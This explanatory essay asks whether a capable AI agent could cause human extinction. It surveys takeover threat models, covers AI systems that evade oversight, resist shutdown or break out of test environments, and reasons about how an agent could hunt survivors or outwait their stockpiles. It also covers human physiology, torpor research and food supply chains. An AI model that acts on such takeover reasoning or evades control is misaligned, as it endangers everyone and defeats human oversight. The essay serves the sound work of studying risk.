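# Why a capable agent could drive humans extinct: daily needs, supply chains, detectability and the case for survivors

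## The argument and what it claims

Human extinction is the death of every living human. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, divides the possible causes into external threats, such as an asteroid impact, and human-made threats, such as war or a catastrophic physics accident. Artificial intelligence is a human-made threat, but an unusual one, because in the scenario researchers discuss most, people build a machine that can act on its own and lose control of it, so the threat is an actor with aims. Writers on AI risk disagree about how hard it would be for such an actor to kill everyone. Some think it would be easy, because people need supplies every day and get them from far away. Others think humans are too numerous and scattered for anything to reach them all.

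The dispute concerns a capable agent, meaning an actor (usually an AI system or a group of them) that can plan, act in the physical world and control large resources.

### The premises

Writers who think humans are vulnerable tend to state their reasons piecemeal. Put together, the reasons form an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Every person needs food, water, air and warmth continuously.
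2. People cannot suspend those needs. They have no dormancy, the state in which some organisms cut their needs so far that they can wait out months or years without supplies.
3. Most people get their food, water and warmth through long supply chains, the sequences of producers, carriers and inputs through which a good reaches its user.
4. A searcher can find the people who leave those chains and live on their own.
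5. Some agent could have the resources either to cut the chains and pursue the survivors, or to make the Earth unlivable.
6. Therefore that agent could cause human extinction.

Much of the disagreement is over the step from a premise about supply chains that covers most people to a conclusion that covers everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh, drawing on the astronomer Martin Rees, accepts that a breakdown of power and food supply would quickly make cities uninhabitable. In the same review, ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several catastrophes in combination. A reader can therefore accept all the claims about daily needs and fragile supplies and still reject the conclusion, believing that a few people somewhere would feed themselves and stay out of reach.

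The fifth premise offers two routes to extinction, which depend on different parts of the argument. An agent that cuts off supplies and pursues survivors has to find people, so its success depends on whether they can hide. An agent that makes the whole planet too hot, too cold or too poisonous for human life does not have to find anyone. This second route relies only on the facts about human bodies in the first two premises, and hiding helps only those who can live sealed off with their own air, water and food. It could also lead to side-effect extinction, which an agent's other activities cause without any aim of killing people. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI system that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale and kills people out of indifference to their survival. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a piece in New Scientist, makes a similar argument by analogy: humans used their cognitive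 abilities to outcompete other species for resources, many of those species died out, and AI systems could likewise deprive humans of what they need to live.

The opposing hypothesis is that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for an AI to wipe them out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, describes this as the starting point of a RAND study, which concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. If people are adaptable, those who lose one source of food will find another, and a broken supply chain is less deadly than it looks. If they are plentiful, even a tiny fraction of survivors is a large number of people. If they are dispersed, no single event reaches all of them, and an AI looking for survivors has to search the whole planet.

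The opposing hypothesis rules out every route to extinction, so the argument needs only one workable route to refute it. But "resources" has no fixed size, and the argument is too easy to win if the agent is assumed to have enough of them. Few people would deny that an agent with control of all the world's industry and unlimited time could drive humans extinct. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which is sceptical that extinction would follow a takeover, still grants that everyone would die if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive of any kind to keep people alive. The conclusion is far from obvious for an agent with only a rented data centre and a bank account. It is therefore more useful to ask how much an agent would need, and whether it could get that much while people could still stop it.

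### Could and would

The conclusion is only about ability. It leaves open whether anyone will build such an agent, and whether the agent would want people dead or would pursue something that kills them. Several writers deliberately separate these questions. Vermeer's team studied only whether an AI could succeed in causing extinction, not whether it would try. Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, also sets motive aside. He asks what would happen if, for some strange reason, people kept building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He defends the exercise by saying that "we'd be in trouble if this happened" is an important point by itself.

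The case that such agents will exist and turn against people needs other premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes that case with six. It rests on the idea that an agent much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have an instrumental incentive to seek power over them if its objectives were bad, because power would help it achieve whatever it wanted. *Facing AI extinction* adds that people might knowingly build and release such a system, since many would deploy an AI with a 99 percent chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful even if it also had a 1 percent chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. Neither point bears on how hard humans are to kill. Someone could accept all of Carlsmith's premises and still believe that the resulting agent would rule over a large living population, or could think humanity very fragile and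 expect that no agent will ever try to wipe it out.

Direct evidence about the conclusion is out of reach. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that researchers should not test the hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident that AI could not cause extinction. It adds that even less direct tests usually require building powerful AI, which increases the risk if the risk is real. The individual premises are easier to study because testing them doesn't require building a dangerous machine. They concern ordinary empirical questions, such as how long a person lives without water, how much food a city holds and how well aircraft can find people in a forest.

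### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

People use "the end of humanity" to mean very different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a catastrophe along three dimensions: whether humans survive biologically, how much civilisational capacity they keep, and how much meaningful control they have over their own affairs. A catastrophe can be severe on one dimension and less so on another. For example, a large and healthy population could be permanently powerless, and a disaster that killed most of humanity could leave survivors able to rebuild. The paper therefore distinguishes human extinction from irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and disasters that people recover from.

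Collapse is the loss of states, industry and trade over most of the world, with people still alive, and it may or may not be reversible. Takeover is the seizure of effectively all power by AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Redwood Research's definition excludes power that AI systems get by paying or trading with humans, as long as the systems largely keep their side of the deals. A takeover could kill nobody, everybody, or some number in between. All three outcomes can fall under the wider term existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines that term to cover both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. An estimate of existential risk can therefore include outcomes in which people survive, although readers often take it as the chance that everyone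 dies.

Sources define "extinction" differently. Vermeer's team counted only the death of every human. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes, defined it as a world population below 5,000, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Redwood Research requires that an AI takeover cause the death of every human within 300 years. It counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their mind, without consent, into someone extremely different. It does not count a person as dead if they agree to live on as a digital copy, and it does not call it extinction if humanity makes an informed choice to end.

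Suppose that 3,000 people survive on a remote island. Under the tournament's rule, humanity is already extinct. Under Vermeer's it is not, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Under Redwood Research's rule, the answer depends on what happens later. The takeover caused extinction if the islanders' descendants die out two centuries later because an AI's industry has ruined their climate, but not if they last four centuries. This long window matters because the argument's premises don't require extinction to be fast. An agent in secure control of the planet could take generations to do what a war or a plague would have to do in months or years.

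### How an agent differs from a hazard

Much of the confidence that some people would always survive comes from thinking about events such as impacts, eruptions and epidemics. An asteroid strikes once, and the dust and cold last for years and then clear. The disaster does not adapt to reach people who survived in a sheltered valley. An epidemic lasts longer and spreads, but it depends on contact between people, and immunity slows it down. In both cases the survivors' task is to outlast the danger.

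A capable agent can observe who is left and act again. Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99 percent of people, leaving more than 800,000 alive. If nothing follows, any later population would descend from those survivors. But if an agent made another attempt with the same rate of success, about 80 people would be left, and one more attempt would probably leave nobody.

A constant success rate overstates the agent's chances, however, because the survivors of each round are the people who were most remote, best supplied or most careful. Vermeer also expects that communities facing a species-ending epidemic would cut themselves off. Each round should be harder than the one before, unless the agent learns faster than the survivors do. The argument therefore depends more on the premise about finding people than it would if the success rate stayed constant. Participants in the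 tournament rated AI the most likely cause of extinction, and Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because an AI "can deliberately hunt down survivors".

Some forecasters doubt that an AI would go to the trouble of killing everyone. They reason that large populations already live in remote and harsh places, and that an AI might leave them alone because they pose no threat, at least until they start to rebuild. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, by the AI safety education group AISafety.info, reports this view and replies that survivors would still have to live with the side effects of whatever the AI did next. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would in effect be a technological civilisation of its own. Its industry would stop growing only when it ran short of matter and energy, whereas an explosion is limited by its blast radius and a disease by antibodies.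 Long before reaching that limit, the industry could use up or overheat the places where people live. The group says people could survive if nobody builds such a system, if its developers align it with human values or keep it under control, if someone stops it partway, or if it cares about humans even a little.

An agent also has weaknesses that an asteroid lacks. A machine needs electricity, replacement parts and, for now, human workers, so an AI that destroyed the economy too early would destroy what it depends on. People can also fight an agent, deceive it or bargain with it. Redwood Research points out that an AI might do better by killing fewer people, for example to keep human allies during a transition. Because an agent can act again, it is more dangerous than a hazard of the same initial force, but only if it still works after its first attack.

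### The question in public

These arguments reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views. Earlier that summer, both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted at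 least four occasions since 2023 on which people more senior than Coxon had said much the same as he did.

Most of the coverage was vague about how AI could kill everyone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had given no proof and no specific examples that the public or regulators could act on. The Axios journalists who reported the warnings took them seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed weapons in the hands of bad actors, attacks on infrastructure, and systems that evade oversight and resist shutdown. These are ways to start a catastrophe or lose control of an AI, but they don't explain what happens to a farming village that never depended on the infrastructure, or why the last survivors could not stay alive.

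Some of the wording was also imprecise. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which groups together outcomes that the argument has to distinguish. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, was more precise. In remarks quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he said he expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and added that "most people could die". He forecast a takeover and warned of mass death, but did not predict extinction.

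## What a body needs each day and why it cannot be paused

The first two premises of the argument are that the human body needs supplies continuously and that it cannot go dormant. How vulnerable this makes people to an attacker depends on how much a body uses and how long it can survive without supplies.

### Daily needs and survival times

Aid agencies plan emergency rations around 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day, the standard in the Sphere Association's humanitarian relief manual, *The Sphere Handbook* (2018). Averaged over the day, that is about 100 watts, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. The figure is a population average, so someone digging fields all day needs more and a toddler needs less.

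People need 2.5 to 3 litres of water a day to survive, counting the water in their food, according to a training brief from the Sphere Project. The brief sets the minimum supply at 15 litres a day, which leaves some for cooking and washing. Burning 2,100 kcal of food takes about 440 litres of oxygen, or a little over 0.6 kg. The body also has to stay within a few degrees of 37 °C. Doctors diagnose hypothermia when core temperature falls below 35 °C, and heatstroke becomes likely above about 40 °C.

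Without oxygen, the brain suffers lasting damage within about five minutes. Immersion in near-freezing water can kill in about an hour. Someone who takes neither food nor fluids dies of dehydration in about a week, according to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany. The same study puts average survival at two to three months for a person of normal weight who drinks but does not eat.

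The best-known evidence on starvation comes from Irish hunger strikers, who drank water and whose fasts have exact dates. Bobby Sands, an IRA prisoner in the Maze prison near Belfast, died in 1981 after 66 days, and the nine other men who died in that strike lasted between 46 and 73. The review *Intermittent Fasting* also records the 1920 deaths of Terence MacSwiney after 74 days and Joseph Murphy after 76. Some medical experts in 1920 declared such long fasts impossible, and many people suspected that someone was secretly feeding the prisoners. Macfie (1920), in *Death from Starvation*, replied that the fasts were physiologically unsurprising and that a man named Succi had already fasted for 45 days. The hunger strikers died after 46 to 76 days, so two months is a safer planning figure than three.

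Simple arithmetic gives much the same answer. A lean adult might carry 12 kg of fat, which holds about 108,000 kcal. Someone lying still burns roughly 1,600 kcal a day, so the fat would last 67 days. This is a rough estimate, because a starving body also breaks down muscle, slows its metabolism somewhat and usually dies before using all its fat.

A hunger striker resting in bed has it easier than a starving person who has to carry water or run from something, because exertion burns the body's reserves faster. Long fasts can also cause amnesia, delusions and psychotic episodes. Eating again after a long fast can set off refeeding syndrome, a life-threatening disturbance of the metabolism.

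### Organisms that can wait

Many animals survive the same shortage by needing less. In torpor, an animal lowers its metabolism and body temperature for a limited time. Hibernation is a longer seasonal pattern of repeated bouts of torpor, according to HHMI, a US funder of medical research. *Sedative Agents, Synthetic Torpor, and Long-Haul Space Travel* (Cahill, Matveychuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 30 to 50 percent of mammal species can lower their temperature and metabolism in this way.

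The arctic ground squirrel is an extreme hibernator. Its body can cool to −2.9 °C, its heart slows from 200–300 beats a minute to three or four, and its metabolism drops by more than 99 percent. It has to warm up and wake periodically, partly to clear waste products. A black bear cools much less, from 36 °C to about 30 °C, but its metabolism falls to around a quarter of the basal rate, which is lower than the cooling alone would explain. Its heart may beat only nine times a minute. It can live off its fat for up to seven months without eating, drinking, urinating or defecating.

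Other organisms can shut down almost completely. Tardigrades, animals up to about a millimetre long that live in moss and sediment, can lose nearly all their water and curl into a dry pellet with almost no measurable metabolism. Some have revived and laid eggs after 30 years in frozen moss. Bacterial spores can survive for decades without food. In 2005, a roughly 2,000-year-old date palm seed from the ruins of Masada in Israel germinated. Seeds can survive droughts of unpredictable length because each extra year of dormancy uses almost none of their stored energy.

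Dormancy can get an animal through a bad winter, but some of its drawbacks matter more when the danger is an agent that can search for dens. HHMI notes that hibernating animals are largely immobile, which makes them easy prey, and that their immune systems are suppressed. People exterminated the brown bear in Britain even though it could go for months without food. A dormant human would produce less heat and smoke than an active one, but could not run away.

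### Inducing torpor in people

Humans have nothing comparable to hibernation. Sleep lowers the metabolic rate by only about 15 percent, according to Popular Science's *Hibernation scientists studying squirrels could get humans to deep space*. In the cold, a healthy person shivers and burns more fuel. A few people have survived very low body temperatures, including a Swedish doctor who recovered from 13.7 °C after falling under ice in Norway in 1999. Nagoya University's *Scientists discover the brain circuit that times a state of low metabolism* treats such cases as a hint that human torpor may be possible. But the doctor lived because a hospital team circulated her blood and rewarmed her.

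Mice can enter a brief daily torpor but do not hibernate. In 2020, scientists at the Japanese institute RIKEN kept mice cold and slow for several days by stimulating certain cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, as RIKEN's *人工冬眠で変わる腸内細菌のバランス* (2026) recounts. In their newest experiment, they looked at side effects. The mix of gut bacteria changed sharply, with a surge of *E. coli* in the small intestine, and then returned to normal as the mice recovered. The team saw no clear damage to the gut.

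That method manipulates brain cells directly. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Induction of a torpor-like hypothermic and hypometabolic state in rodents by ultrasound*, avoided this by fixing a small ultrasound probe to each mouse's head and aiming it at the preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus that helps control body temperature. Core temperature fell by about 3.3 °C and oxygen use by 37 percent, and both recovered within about an hour. By using a thermometer inside each mouse to switch the ultrasound on and off, the team kept four mice near 33 °C for about 24 hours. The Chinese science reporter 许 (2026), in *科学家首次精确定位调控冬眠的关键脑回路*, reports that the method also cooled rats, which do not naturally enter torpor, but only by 1 to 2 °C.

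Work in 2026 moved closer to true hibernation. Siniša Hrvatin's group at MIT found the cells that switch on deep torpor in Syrian hamsters, in a part of the brain called the preoptic area. Xu reports that activating them cooled the animals to 13 °C. A team in Japan has found the same cell type in marmosets, small monkeys that do not enter torpor, and is trying to activate it. Nobody has yet checked whether humans have the circuit. *Artificial hibernation*, a review of the field, reports that Chinese researchers cooled macaques stably by acting on the brain in 2022.

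People would save less energy in artificial torpor than mice do, because most of the saving in mice comes from no longer heating the body and from the slower chemistry of cold tissue. *Hot take on a cool topic* compares mice in artificial torpor at two room temperatures. At 20 °C their oxygen use falls by about 75 percent, but at 32 °C, where a mouse hardly needs to heat itself, it barely changes. A large animal spends a smaller share of its energy on keeping warm and takes longer to cool. People would therefore need something more like a bear's hibernation, which slows the metabolism more than cooling alone does.

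Nobody knows what months of torpor would do to human memory, either. *How memories may survive hibernation* (Mackenzie, 2026) describes encouraging evidence from mice, which lost and regrew half of the connections in their memory centres while the main hubs survived.

Medical cooling is the closest thing to pausing a human body that is now in use. Doctors sedate a patient and hold the body at 32–34 °C, which Cahill and colleagues report has been done safely for up to 14 days. Oxygen use falls by about 6 percent for each degree of cooling, so it falls by at most about 30 percent at 32 °C. Cahill and colleagues also cite trials in which cooling improved survival after cardiac arrest, but *Synthetic torpor in the rat protects the heart from ischaemia-reperfusion injury* reports that more recent clinical data do not support a benefit, possibly because the body reacts to the cold with shivering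 and an unstable heartbeat.

Drugs can slow metabolism somewhat without the cold. *Can humans hibernate their way to Mars?* (2026), a Guardian article, describes an experiment in which Clifton Callaway of the University of Pittsburgh kept healthy volunteers sedated for five days. Their metabolic rate fell by 20 percent and they consumed 30 percent fewer calories. NASA funded the work, and the European Space Agency (ESA) funds a group in Bologna that hopes to test ultrasound on volunteers soon. Matteo Cerri, who works on the Bologna project, expects human torpor within 10 to 15 years. Christiane Hahn, who oversees space biology at ESA, thinks it will take several decades, and says researchers understand how to induce torpor much better than how to bring someone out of it.

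The table applies these rates to the 12 kg of fat from the earlier calculation. It leaves out water, muscle loss and the squirrel's periodic waking.

| State | Energy use compared with a resting person | How long the fat lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Resting person | 100% | 67 days |
| Sedated volunteer | 80% | 84 days |
| Patient at 32 °C | 70% | 96 days |
| Metabolism cut as far as a bear's | 25% | 270 days |
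| Metabolism cut as far as an arctic ground squirrel's | 1% | 18 years |

People cannot yet pause their daily needs. The methods tried on humans so far gain about a month, and the person needs nursing throughout. This limit could weaken if research into slowing human metabolism succeeds, but even a bear's metabolism would carry someone through only one bad season and a few months more.

### Living on a stockpile

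People can also wait by storing food outside the body. Dry grain holds about 3,600 kcal per kilogram, so one person's daily 2,100 kcal takes a little under 0.6 kg of grain, or about 210 kg a year. A thousand people waiting for ten years need about 2,100 tonnes.

That much grain would fill a cube about 14 metres on a side and, at a few hundred dollars a tonne, would cost less than a million dollars. Wheat sealed without oxygen stays edible for decades. A diet of grain alone would cause scurvy and other deficiencies, but vitamins take up little room. The need for food alone would therefore not stop a prepared group from hiding for ten years.

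Water and oxygen weigh more than the grain. At 3 litres a day each, the thousand people drink about 11,000 tonnes of water in ten years, and at 15 litres a day they use about 55,000. If they are sealed off from the outside air, they also consume some 2,300 tonnes of oxygen, slightly more than the weight of the grain, and must remove the carbon dioxide they breathe out. They can cut these amounts drastically by recycling water or drawing it from a well, and by splitting water to make oxygen. But then they depend on pumps, filters, a power supply and spare parts, and a failed carbon dioxide scrubber would kill them much sooner than running out of grain.

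Space planners also have to provide for these daily needs. ESA's *Hibernate for a trip to Mars, the bear way* (2022) puts the supplies for a two-year return flight at 30 kg per astronaut per day, or about 22 tonnes each. Callaway estimates the food for a Mars trip at only about 300 kg per person. ESA thinks hibernation could shrink the spacecraft by a third.

A stockpile also has a fixed end date. This matters little if people can estimate how long the danger will last, as with the few years of cold after a large asteroid impact, because they can store enough for that period plus a margin. But an agent might break down in a month or stay in control for centuries. Suppose it has the same chance *p* each year of failing or giving up. A store that lasts *n* years then outlasts it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10 percent, a ten-year store gives the group a 65 percent chance of outlasting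 the agent. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance is under 10 percent, and the group would need a store for about 70 years to have even odds. An agent that knew about the shelter might only have to wait for the supplies to run out.

With the 30 percent saving that torpor gave Callaway's volunteers, a ten-year food store would last about 14 years, and people with a bear's metabolism could make it last about 50. Someone would still have to stay awake to look after the machines and the sleepers. To be sure of outlasting a threat of unknown length, people would have to produce food, water and air as fast as they use them, which requires light or fuel, working equipment and usually contact with the outside.

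### Slow replacement

People also age while they wait. If a group enters a shelter at an average age of 30 and has no children there, hardly anyone will be able to have them when the group comes out three decades later. If the group does have children, it needs more food and space, and adults to raise them. Real hibernation might reduce this problem too. HHMI reports that Hrvatin's team slowed markers of ageing in mice with artificial torpor, and that the fall in body temperature mattered most.

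Humans replace their losses slowly even in good conditions. Pregnancy takes nine months and usually produces one baby. Breastfeeding tends to delay the next pregnancy, and a girl can't have children until she is well over ten years old. A brown rat, by contrast, is pregnant for about three weeks, has around eight young at a time, and can breed within a few months of birth.

The Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, show roughly how fast people can multiply. In the first half of the twentieth century they had good food, access to medicine and almost no birth control, and their numbers grew by about 4 percent a year, which doubles a population in 18 years. If an epidemic killed 99.99 percent of people, the 800,000 survivors would need about 235 years to get back to eight billion at that rate, and more than 900 years at 1 percent a year.

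Slow population recovery is a large advantage for an agent that can strike repeatedly. A population growing by 4 percent a year gains 48 percent in ten years, so an attacker that killed a third of it every decade would cancel out the growth. Survivors short of food and medicine would grow more slowly or shrink, so smaller losses would stop them recovering.

Rats also show that a species can survive without dormancy. They cannot hibernate, yet after centuries of poisoning and trapping, people have cleared them only from islands and a few other places where newcomers can be kept out. Rats survive mainly because they breed fast and eat many kinds of food. Humans also have a broad diet but breed slowly, which is probably a more serious weakness against a persistent enemy than being unable to hibernate.

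### Need without dependence

Everyone needs food and water every day, but that does not mean everyone needs a shop, a lorry or a farm. The Hadza of northern Tanzania get much of their food by hunting and gathering. A camp of 25 people needs about 50,000 kcal a day, and foragers can find that in tubers, honey, berries and game within walking distance. They would die as quickly as city dwellers without water, but they can drink from a stream that keeps flowing during a power cut a thousand kilometres away.

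Physiology determines how long a person survives after their supply stops, but not whether anyone could stop every supply at once. To starve a forager, an agent would have to drive them off their land or ruin it. To starve a household with a well and a year's grain, it would have to do the same for more than a year. Air is different because almost nobody stores it and foragers breathe the same atmosphere as everyone else.

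## How food, water and power reach people, and what happens when supply stops

Few people could live as the Hadza do. The United Nations estimates that about 45 percent of the world's people live in cities and another 36 percent in towns. Even on an emergency ration of 2,100 kcal per person a day, a city of ten million needs nearly 6,000 tonnes of grain daily, and almost all of it comes from outside the city. The death toll from an interruption would depend on how many steps in the supply chain fail together, how much food and water people have stored, and what they can do by hand.

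### From a wheat field to a loaf

A wheat farmer can save part of one harvest as seed for the next. Maize farmers mostly buy new seed each year because they plant hybrids that breeders design to yield well for a single season.

The crop then needs nutrients. Factories take hydrogen from natural gas or coal, combine it with nitrogen from the air to make ammonia, and turn much of the ammonia into urea, the white grains that farmers spread on fields. By the usual estimate, a little under half of the world's people eat food that farmers could not grow without this synthetic nitrogen. Factories make phosphate fertiliser by dissolving phosphate rock in sulphuric acid, and most of the sulphur for the acid is a by-product of refining oil and gas.

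Diesel runs the tractor and the combine harvester. After the harvest, the farmer dries and stores the grain, a mill grinds it, and a bakery makes the bread. Ships, trains and lorries carry the grain and flour from one place to the next. The customer often pays through a bank's computers.

| Step | Need for electricity | What people can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Low for saved wheat, high for commercial seed | Sow grain from the last harvest |
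| Fertiliser | High | Spread manure, grow beans and clover |
| Fuel | High, for refineries and filling stations | Use up stocks, then turn to draft animals |
| Ploughing and harvesting | Low, but machines need diesel | Use animals and hand tools |
| Irrigation | Often high, for pumps | Rely on rain and gravity-fed canals |
| Drying and storage | Moderate, for fans and dryers | Dry grain in the sun and seal it |
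| Milling and baking | High in factories | Grind by hand, or boil the grain whole |
| Transport | Low for lorries, high for signals and ordering systems | Use carts, boats and paper orders |
| Payment | High for cards and transfers | Use cash, credit or rationing |

People have done every one of these jobs without electricity, and in some places they still do. A long power failure is dangerous because it interrupts so many of them at once. A lorry can run without mains power, for example, but it refuels at pumps that need it. The non-electric methods also work best where the grain is. A farming family can boil its own wheat the day the power fails, while a family in a city flat has to wait for a delivery.

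### Piped water

Water has a shorter supply chain than bread, but people store less of it. Pumps lift it from a river, reservoir or well to a treatment plant, where workers filter it and add a disinfectant such as chlorine. More pumps fill tanks and towers, and gravity carries the water from there to the taps. In a few cities, including New York, most of the water flows downhill from mountain reservoirs. Elsewhere, the towers often run dry within about a day after the pumps stop, unless the waterworks has generators and fuel.

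Supplying a city by lorry is much harder for water than for food. At 15 litres each, ten million people need 150,000 tonnes of water a day, or about 6,000 tanker loads. Their daily grain would fit in about 230 lorries. A determined government might truck in a big city's food for months, but it could hardly do the same for water.

Most cities stand on a river or lake, so few of their people would die of thirst. Disease would be the greater danger, because sewage systems need pumps too, and sewage would flow into the rivers people drink from. Boiling the water or adding a little bleach would prevent most of these infections while fuel and bleach lasted. Many residents would leave for the countryside, where hand pumps and springs would still work.

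### How much slack there is

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2026) expects farmers to harvest about 3 billion tonnes of cereals in 2026, slightly more than the world will use in the season. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecasts that stocks at the end of the season will equal 32.4 percent of a year's use, or about four months' worth.

The grain could keep people alive for longer than that, because they eat less than half of it directly. Most of the rest feeds animals, and some becomes ethanol. If 8.3 billion people each lived on an emergency ration of 210 kg of grain a year, they would need about 1,740 million tonnes a year, so the stocks would last between six and seven months. But China holds roughly half of the stocks, and nobody has a plan for sharing them out.

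Countries will trade about 508 million tonnes of cereals this season, 17 percent of what the world uses. If all grain trade stopped, most of the supply would therefore still be in the countries where people eat it, but the halt would be disastrous for countries that import most of their food. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) notes that exporters such as Argentina and Brazil also depend heavily on imported fertiliser, and that their farmers could respond to high fertiliser prices by using less or switching crops.

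### The Gulf in 2026

One important part of this system failed in the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Before the war, about a third of the world's traded urea and nearly half of its seaborne sulphur passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Wongcha-um and Ghoshal (2026) report in *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* that Iran then tightened its control of the strait and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

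Arita, Wang and Glauber (2026) estimate in *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks* that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked about 21 million tonnes a year of urea export capacity. That is roughly a tenth of world urea production. The price of urea rose to its highest level since 2022 (World Bank, *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*). In late June an interim deal to end the war let more cargoes out (Maritime Logistics Professional, *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz*, 2026), but the recovery did not last. At the end of October, Rahman (2026), in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*, put the Middle East's fertilizer exports at less than a third of their former level.

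Replacement supplies came faster for some fertilisers than for others. By mid-September, six and a half months into the war, urea and ammonia prices had fallen back towards pre-war levels, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026). Phosphate was still scarce and expensive because manufacturers could not get enough sulphur. Much of the difference probably comes from how ammonia and sulphur are produced. Many countries can make ammonia from air and either gas or coal, so factories outside the Gulf could make up part of the loss. Refineries produce sulphur only as fast as they process fuel, and nobody can quickly make much more. Prices also fall when farmers buy less, so lower prices don't prove that supply has recovered.

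World cereal production in 2026 was only 1.7 percent below the previous year's record, and FAO attributes the fall in rice mostly to poor profits for producers and El Niño weather. In November world food prices were 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Many farmers in the northern hemisphere already had fertiliser for the spring when the war began, which probably helped. The next harvest may suffer more. FAO reports that expensive fuel and fertiliser are discouraging planting for 2027, and that South African farmers could sow about 10 percent less maize. A senior UN official warned in November that the shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity, according to Gulf News' *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

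Water was a more immediate worry in the Gulf itself. The six Gulf monarchies get most of their drinking water by removing salt from seawater, and most have few alternatives. Arab Center Washington DC's *War on Iran* estimates that most of these states store enough water for two to fifteen days at current consumption. Consumption averages 560 litres per person per day, so people could use much less. The United Arab Emirates plans to make a two-day reserve last 45 days under severe rationing.

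Attacks in the spring damaged several desalination plants but did not seriously interrupt supply in the monarchies. A damaged plant on an Iranian island, which had served about 30 villages, was still out of service a month later. On 17 July, Iranian strikes damaged many of the generating units at a plant in Kuwait that produces both electricity and water (Hammerschlag, *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant*, 2026). Kuwait gets about 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination. Its government said it had contained the fire there and activated emergency plans, and the next day it reported a fire at another plant (Gulf Times, *Fire erupts at Kuwaiti power and water desalination plant following Iranian attack*, 2026).

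Kuwait had been through worse after the Gulf War of 1990–91, when it had almost no fresh water of its own and households received water only a few days a week. Full recovery took years, according to Arab Center Washington DC. Kuwaitis survived on emergency deliveries by tanker, which depended on other places having water, fuel and vehicles to spare. In 2026, too, most of the world's factories, ports and farms kept running and could help. The 2026 disruption is therefore good evidence that markets can absorb a regional shock, but we can't infer much from it about a failure that reaches every region at once.

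### Losing industry everywhere

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models a worldwide loss of electrical grids caused by a solar storm, a war, a cyberattack or an extreme pandemic. It covers maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57 percent of the calories people eat.

The study divided the world's farmland into squares about nine kilometres across. For each crop, it used a statistical model to relate the yield in a square to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, while allowing for climate and soil. It then lowered the industrial inputs in the model to estimate how far yields would fall.

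Farmers still have fuel in the first year, because the world has about 147 million tonnes of diesel in storage above ground and agriculture uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Fertiliser and pesticide use drops to around a tenth of normal as farmers share out what is left, and irrigation that relies on powered pumps stops. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, synthetic fertiliser or pesticides, and they plough with cattle.

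| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Yields fall furthest where farming is most industrial. North America and Oceania lose almost 48 percent in the later years, and some areas of central Europe could lose 75 percent. Africa loses about 26 percent, with little difference between the two periods, because many of its farmers already use few of these inputs.

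The true losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had no adequate data on seed varieties, farmers' skills, hand tools or the health of draft animals, and they expect most of these omissions to make their estimate of the losses too low. An earlier estimate, which assumed a return to pre-industrial yields, put the loss at 60 percent. The method also compares farms that use many inputs today with farms that use few, but a farmer in Iowa who suddenly lost diesel and fertiliser would not have the seed, oxen and experience of someone who has always farmed without them. The result for Africa is less certain because the model fits low yields badly and many African squares lacked data.

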